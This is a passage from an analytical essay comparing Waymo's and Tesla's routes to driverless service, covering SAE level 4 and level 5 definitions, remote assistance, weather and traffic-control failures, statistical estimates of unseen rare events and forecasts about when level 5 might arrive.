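Waymo warns in the last of its ten lessons that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". It argues that people supervising a car unconsciously handle situations that a driverless car would have to resolve itself, so only driverless miles reveal them. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying this, since it has by far the most driverless miles. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would hold its competitors to stricter requirements.

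Tesla's case depends on the size of its customer fleet. In April 2026 Elluswamy said owners had driven nearly 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). A company with a few thousand cars of its own could not collect nearly as many rare situations to train on.

When Waymo published its warning in August, Tesla had driven under a million miles without a monitor. It has now driven about ten times as many, in several cities, with software developed from a level 2 product. The warning was wrong if it meant that nobody could reach driverless service this way.

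Tesla's experience fits the narrower claim about what supervision hides. An owner whose car stopped in a dead-end street would have reversed out, and the problem might never have looked important. Some faults have also persisted. In September 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin turned into a car park and hit a metal chain across the entrance, and another did the same in Dallas eight months later.

Lambert pointed out that in October Waymo was driving seven times as far as Tesla across the country. By December the ratio had fallen to about two and a half. Both ratios use Waymo's spring figure of 3.9 million miles a week. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", just after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week. Lambert noted that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average of 406,000.

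Tesla's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show that they are as safe. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, there would be about two crashes with a serious injury or death in 10 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one in eight chance of having none over that distance. California allows Waymo and Zoox to charge for driverless rides but has not yet given Tesla permission to do so.

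### What the order of arrival shows

Systems built from separate modules were the first to reach level 4 on public roads, as predicted, but several other differences between the companies could explain this.

- **Timing.** Waymo had been working for eleven years when it opened in Phoenix. The very large end-to-end models that Tesla relies on hardly existed in 2020, so they could not have won a race that ended then.
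- **Sensors and maps.** Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Thirumalai said that Waymo's models had much better visibility with all three kinds of sensor than with fewer. A modular system with cameras alone might have been just as late as Tesla.
- **Business and caution.** Tesla could sell supervised software to millions of owners, so it had less need to remove the driver early. Waymo had no product until it did.
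- **Restricted areas.** Waymo began in dry suburbs with wide roads, and Tesla in a small part of central Austin. This helps to explain how either company reached level 4, but not why Waymo did so first.

With so few companies, nobody can separate these causes by comparing dates. The best evidence would come from one company trying both designs with the same sensors, maps and streets. Waymo says it has at least tried end-to-end systems, and Thirumalai told Axios that, on their own, they fell short of the company's safety standard for a service of its size. That supports keeping some structure around a learned planner, though Waymo has released no figures from its trials. It does not support using a hand-written planner, which Waymo has given up.

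The prediction that engineered systems would come first has held up better than the reason given for it, which was that people could guarantee their safety. Waymo did not wait for a guarantee, and it still approves its software partly by judgement. Separate modules probably helped in 2020 because engineers could find a fault, fix it and test the repair, which is useful even if nobody can prove that the car is safe.

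## What level 5 would require

All the driverless services that now carry the public are level 4, because each one works only in places and conditions its operator has chosen. For level 5, SAE International requires a car to handle the public roads of its region of the world in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. This is less than people often describe, which is a car that can drive anywhere, through anything. SAE lists white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as examples of conditions that might stop both a human driver and a level 5 car. When such conditions begin, the car has to reach a safe stop by itself and wait.

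SAE also concedes that "anywhere", taken literally, might be impossible. A system that can handle every American road is still level 5 if its maker keeps it out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. Only roads open to the public count, so level 5 doesn't require off-road driving. One SAE example is a car that can drive every mapped road in the United States that a person could, which suggests that the maker may rely on a map.

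The word "reasonably" is open to interpretation. A typical driver in Minnesota, on winter tyres, will set out in snow when a typical driver in Georgia would stay home. A developer who used the Georgia driver as the standard could have the car pull over in a few centimetres of snow and still call it level 5.

### Snow, floods and police officers

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reported that the company's cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snowier winters. Snow hides lane markings and makes grip vary from one metre to the next. Waymo's published crash comparison can't show how well its cars handle snow, because none of the cities in it gets much.

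In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell (2026) reported that several cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a November 2026 storm and caused traffic jams. A level 5 car may refuse to cross floodwater, since floods are on SAE's list of exceptions. Blocking the street is harder to excuse, although SAE allows a car to stop in its lane.

Five days later, Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on a Monday, before the next storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel during the storms, but the mayor suggested using that Monday for errands and holiday journeys, so people were still expected to be able to drive while the robotaxis were not running. The pause doesn't prove the cars would have failed, because Waymo may just have been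 cautious, but a level 5 system would have to cope with such a day.

Improvised traffic control is a bigger problem, because human drivers handle it routinely. If a level 3 car meets emergency workers diverting traffic, it can prompt the person on board to take over, but a level 5 car has to follow the workers' directions itself. SAE mentions a police officer announcing over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, and treats the announcement as another input the system must sense.

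Failures of this kind led to California's freeway ban on Waymo. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state acted because three Waymo cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it down. Waymo said that the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The ban took effect on 11 November and will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

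Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere. It was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. Freeways had been open to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Because Waymo's system is level 4, the company could stop using freeways and keep carrying passengers on other roads. Withdrawing a level 5 system from freeways for technical reasons would impose a design limit that level 5 rules out.

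### Roads without maps, shoulders or a signal

Waymo built its record on city streets that it had mapped in advance. On a gravel road with no lane markings, a car has to work out where the edge is and which side to keep to when somebody comes the other way. Tesla's clip of a car reversing along a Chinese mountain road suggests that software can cope with such places, but it doesn't show how reliably.

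A level 5 car may stay in one country, so national rules matter less to the definition than to companies. In *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, the blogger Herger (2026) lists ten countries where Waymo plans to operate, and traffic keeps to the left in three of them, England, Japan and Singapore. Rules can also vary within a country. American states, for example, differ on when drivers on the far side of a divided road have to stop for a school bus.

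Some roads have nowhere safe to stop. Suppose a component fails just after a blind bend on a mountain road, where drivers behind can see only 40 metres ahead. With the braking assumed in the earlier example, a car following at 20 metres per second needs 65 metres to stop, so the faulty car could cause a crash by stopping in its lane. SAE allows a car with a fault to continue in a slow "limp-home mode", which might get it to a wider stretch of road if enough of the system still works. A level 4 developer can avoid the problem by leaving that road off the map.

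Losing the data connection is manageable in a city. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that they often design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they can't contact remote staff in time. In a valley without mobile coverage, a car that needed advice could be stuck until somebody drove past. A level 5 car would need either a satellite link or the ability to solve nearly every problem without help.

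### How much help today's cars get

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". He suspected that remote staff did more than the public realised, but said he didn't know the details.

Waymo published some of them four months later. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Each week the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

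Seventy agents on duty round the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. They therefore cannot watch every car for the whole trip. But if a typical request took 30 seconds, the same staff could answer three on every ride. The staffing figures leave the frequency of requests almost unknown, which is why it matters that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose it.

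Waymo's remote assistance agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The half based in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one, so they may know less about American road rules. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 20 metres per second travels five metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a lot if an agent were steering it remotely but makes little difference when the agent is advising a car that has already stopped.

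Some problems require a person at the roadside. Waymo's American response team handles collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The figure of 70 includes that team but not the tow-truck drivers it calls, so it understates how many people keep the service running.

It is also out of date, because the fleet has grown by about half since February. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan to expand much further. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty at once. If Waymo managed with far fewer, that would be some evidence that its cars needed less help than before.

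SAE permits remote assistance at levels 4 and 5 and sets no limit on how often a car may request it, as long as the system can reach a safe stop without anyone's help. But if a car kept requesting advice about situations that an ordinary driver would handle, its maker would have trouble arguing that it met the definition of level 5.

### No condition can be left out

Level 4 developers can exclude any condition for which they lack evidence, provided the car can recognise the condition. At level 5, the safety claim has to cover every condition a typical driver could manage, including those in which the car has hardly driven.

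A developer would need about 14 million miles in snow without a serious-injury crash to show, by mileage alone, that its car's rate of such crashes in snow is no higher than Waymo's figure for human drivers generally. It would need another 14 million on gravel. Combinations such as snow on gravel at night would also need evidence, because a good record in each condition separately doesn't show that the car can handle them together. Simulation and a sound argument could replace many of those miles. The developer would still have to supply evidence or an argument for each condition, whereas a level 4 developer could exclude that condition from the system's operating conditions.

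Even a complete list of conditions would leave out events nobody thought of. Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke said in 2025 that things a driver might experience once in a lifetime happen to the company's fleet every week or month. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. At four million miles a week, the fleet covers that distance in less than a day and a half.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

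Engineers can estimate how often such surprises are still to come using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. They count the kinds of event that the fleet has encountered exactly once and divide by the miles driven. The result is approximately the chance of encountering a new kind of event in the next mile.

To see why, take one kind of event that happens at a rate of λ per mile. The chance that the fleet meets it exactly once in *n* miles is

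λ*n*e^(−λ*n*).

The chance that the fleet misses it for *n* miles and then meets it in the next one is about

λe^(−λ*n*),

which is the first expression divided by *n*. This is true for every value of λ, so it also holds when we add up all the kinds. The engineers therefore don't need to know how many kinds exist or how rare they are.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has driven 270 million miles and encountered 40 kinds of event exactly once each. A new kind should then appear about every 6.75 million miles. At four million miles a week, that is one every 12 days. If the fleet had 20,000 cars and each drove as far as Waymo's did in February, a new kind would appear every two days at first, but the rate would fall as the mileage accumulated.

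How quickly the rate comes down depends on the shape of the long tail. Here are two invented worlds in which a fleet would have met 40 kinds exactly once, on average, after 270 million miles:

| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of rare event | 109 | 40,000 |
| How often each kind happens | Once in 270 million miles | Once in 270 billion miles |
| Kinds met exactly once so far | 40 | 40 |
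| Kinds met exactly twice so far | 20 | Almost certainly none |
| Miles per new kind now | 6.75 million | 6.75 million |
| Miles per new kind after another billion miles | About 270 million | About 6.8 million |

Koopman has long warned that driving may have a heavy tail of rare events. If it does, fixing each surprise after it happens achieves very little, because the same surprise is unlikely to happen again. In the thin-tailed world, the fleet has encountered 69 of the 109 kinds of rare event, and fixing those would prevent 63 per cent of future rare events. In the heavy-tailed world, it has encountered 40 of 40,000 kinds, and fixing those would prevent 0.1 per cent.

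A developer can use its incident log to judge whether its present approach of finding and fixing surprises is working. The approach is working if surprises often come up a second time. If nearly every surprise is new, the developer needs software that can handle events it has not encountered before.

The estimate counts new kinds of event, not crashes, and a car that slows down for anything strange may handle most of them safely. The count also depends on what engineers treat as one kind. A mattress and a ladder in the road are two kinds of event for a program with a separate rule for each, but only one for a system that avoids any large object. The estimate applies only to more miles like those already driven. Moving from mapped city streets to every public road would bring in events that can't be predicted from the old log, so for level 5 the estimate would probably be too low.

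### Forecasts and bets

The heavy tail is the best reason to think that general learned models are the only route to level 5. Nobody can write 40,000 rules for events that each happen once in 270 billion miles, but a model that understands roads broadly might handle most of them as variations on a few hundred familiar problems. The argument is persuasive about how to build such a car but less helpful in proving it safe, because a network may also treat differently two scenes that look the same to people, which would add kinds of event that engineers don't know to count.

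Level 5 may also have no commercial purpose. A taxi company earns most of its money where many people want rides, and supporting remote gravel roads could cost more than they would ever bring in. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in 2025 that a car either needs a human driver or doesn't, and that "everything else is nuance." He declined to predict a date for level 5 and said the real challenge was building confidence that the system could manage any situation.

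SAE supplies the best answer to the commercial argument against level 5. Only a level 5 car could take somebody who can't drive on every trip that a driver can make. A blind person in a Minnesota village can't use a service that covers only central Phoenix. Serving such people might not earn enough to pay for the development, and governments might have to fund it as they fund rural buses.

Others expect a very long wait. Asked when robotaxis would do more of America's driving than people, Vanhoucke said he didn't know whether it would happen in his lifetime. His answer was about market share, and level 5 could arrive earlier or later. Karpathy describes progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, making a system a thousand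 times more reliable would take five to seven and a half years. But he was describing the years up to 2022, and driverless fleets have grown quickly since he spoke. Waymo's grew from about 2,000 cars in August 2025 to more than twice as many by November 2026.

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In July 2020 Elon Musk said he was confident that Tesla would have the basic functionality for level 5 that year. In 2018 Waymo announced agreements for up to 82,000 cars from Chrysler and Jaguar, about 18 times as many as it has now. In 2016 one AI researcher made a series of even bets that driverless taxis would serve ten American cities by July 2023, and lost. He then guessed that ten of the 50 largest cities would have them about two and a half years later. This guess was much closer, since Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by late 2026.

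Pessimistic predictions have also done badly. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine finding the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Within six years, Google's cars were driving themselves on public roads. Levy and Murnane may still have been right about the rules, since the leading systems now learn such turns from data. In late 2025 a critic wrote that Tesla's approach did not work, but within months Tesla was carrying passengers without safety monitors.

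In the best-known bet on level 5, the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood staked $10,000, to go to charity, in 2022 on whether level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they would. The terms combine two different standards. Driverless taxis already serve several major cities, so Carmack is close to winning if commercial service in cities is enough. But a service that works only in cities is level 4. Under the strict definition of level 5, he needs a car that can also handle snow, gravel roads and police traffic breaks within about three years, and Atwood looks more likely to win. Even under that definition, the two might disagree about the result, because the manufacturer assigns the level and no test can settle whether it is right.
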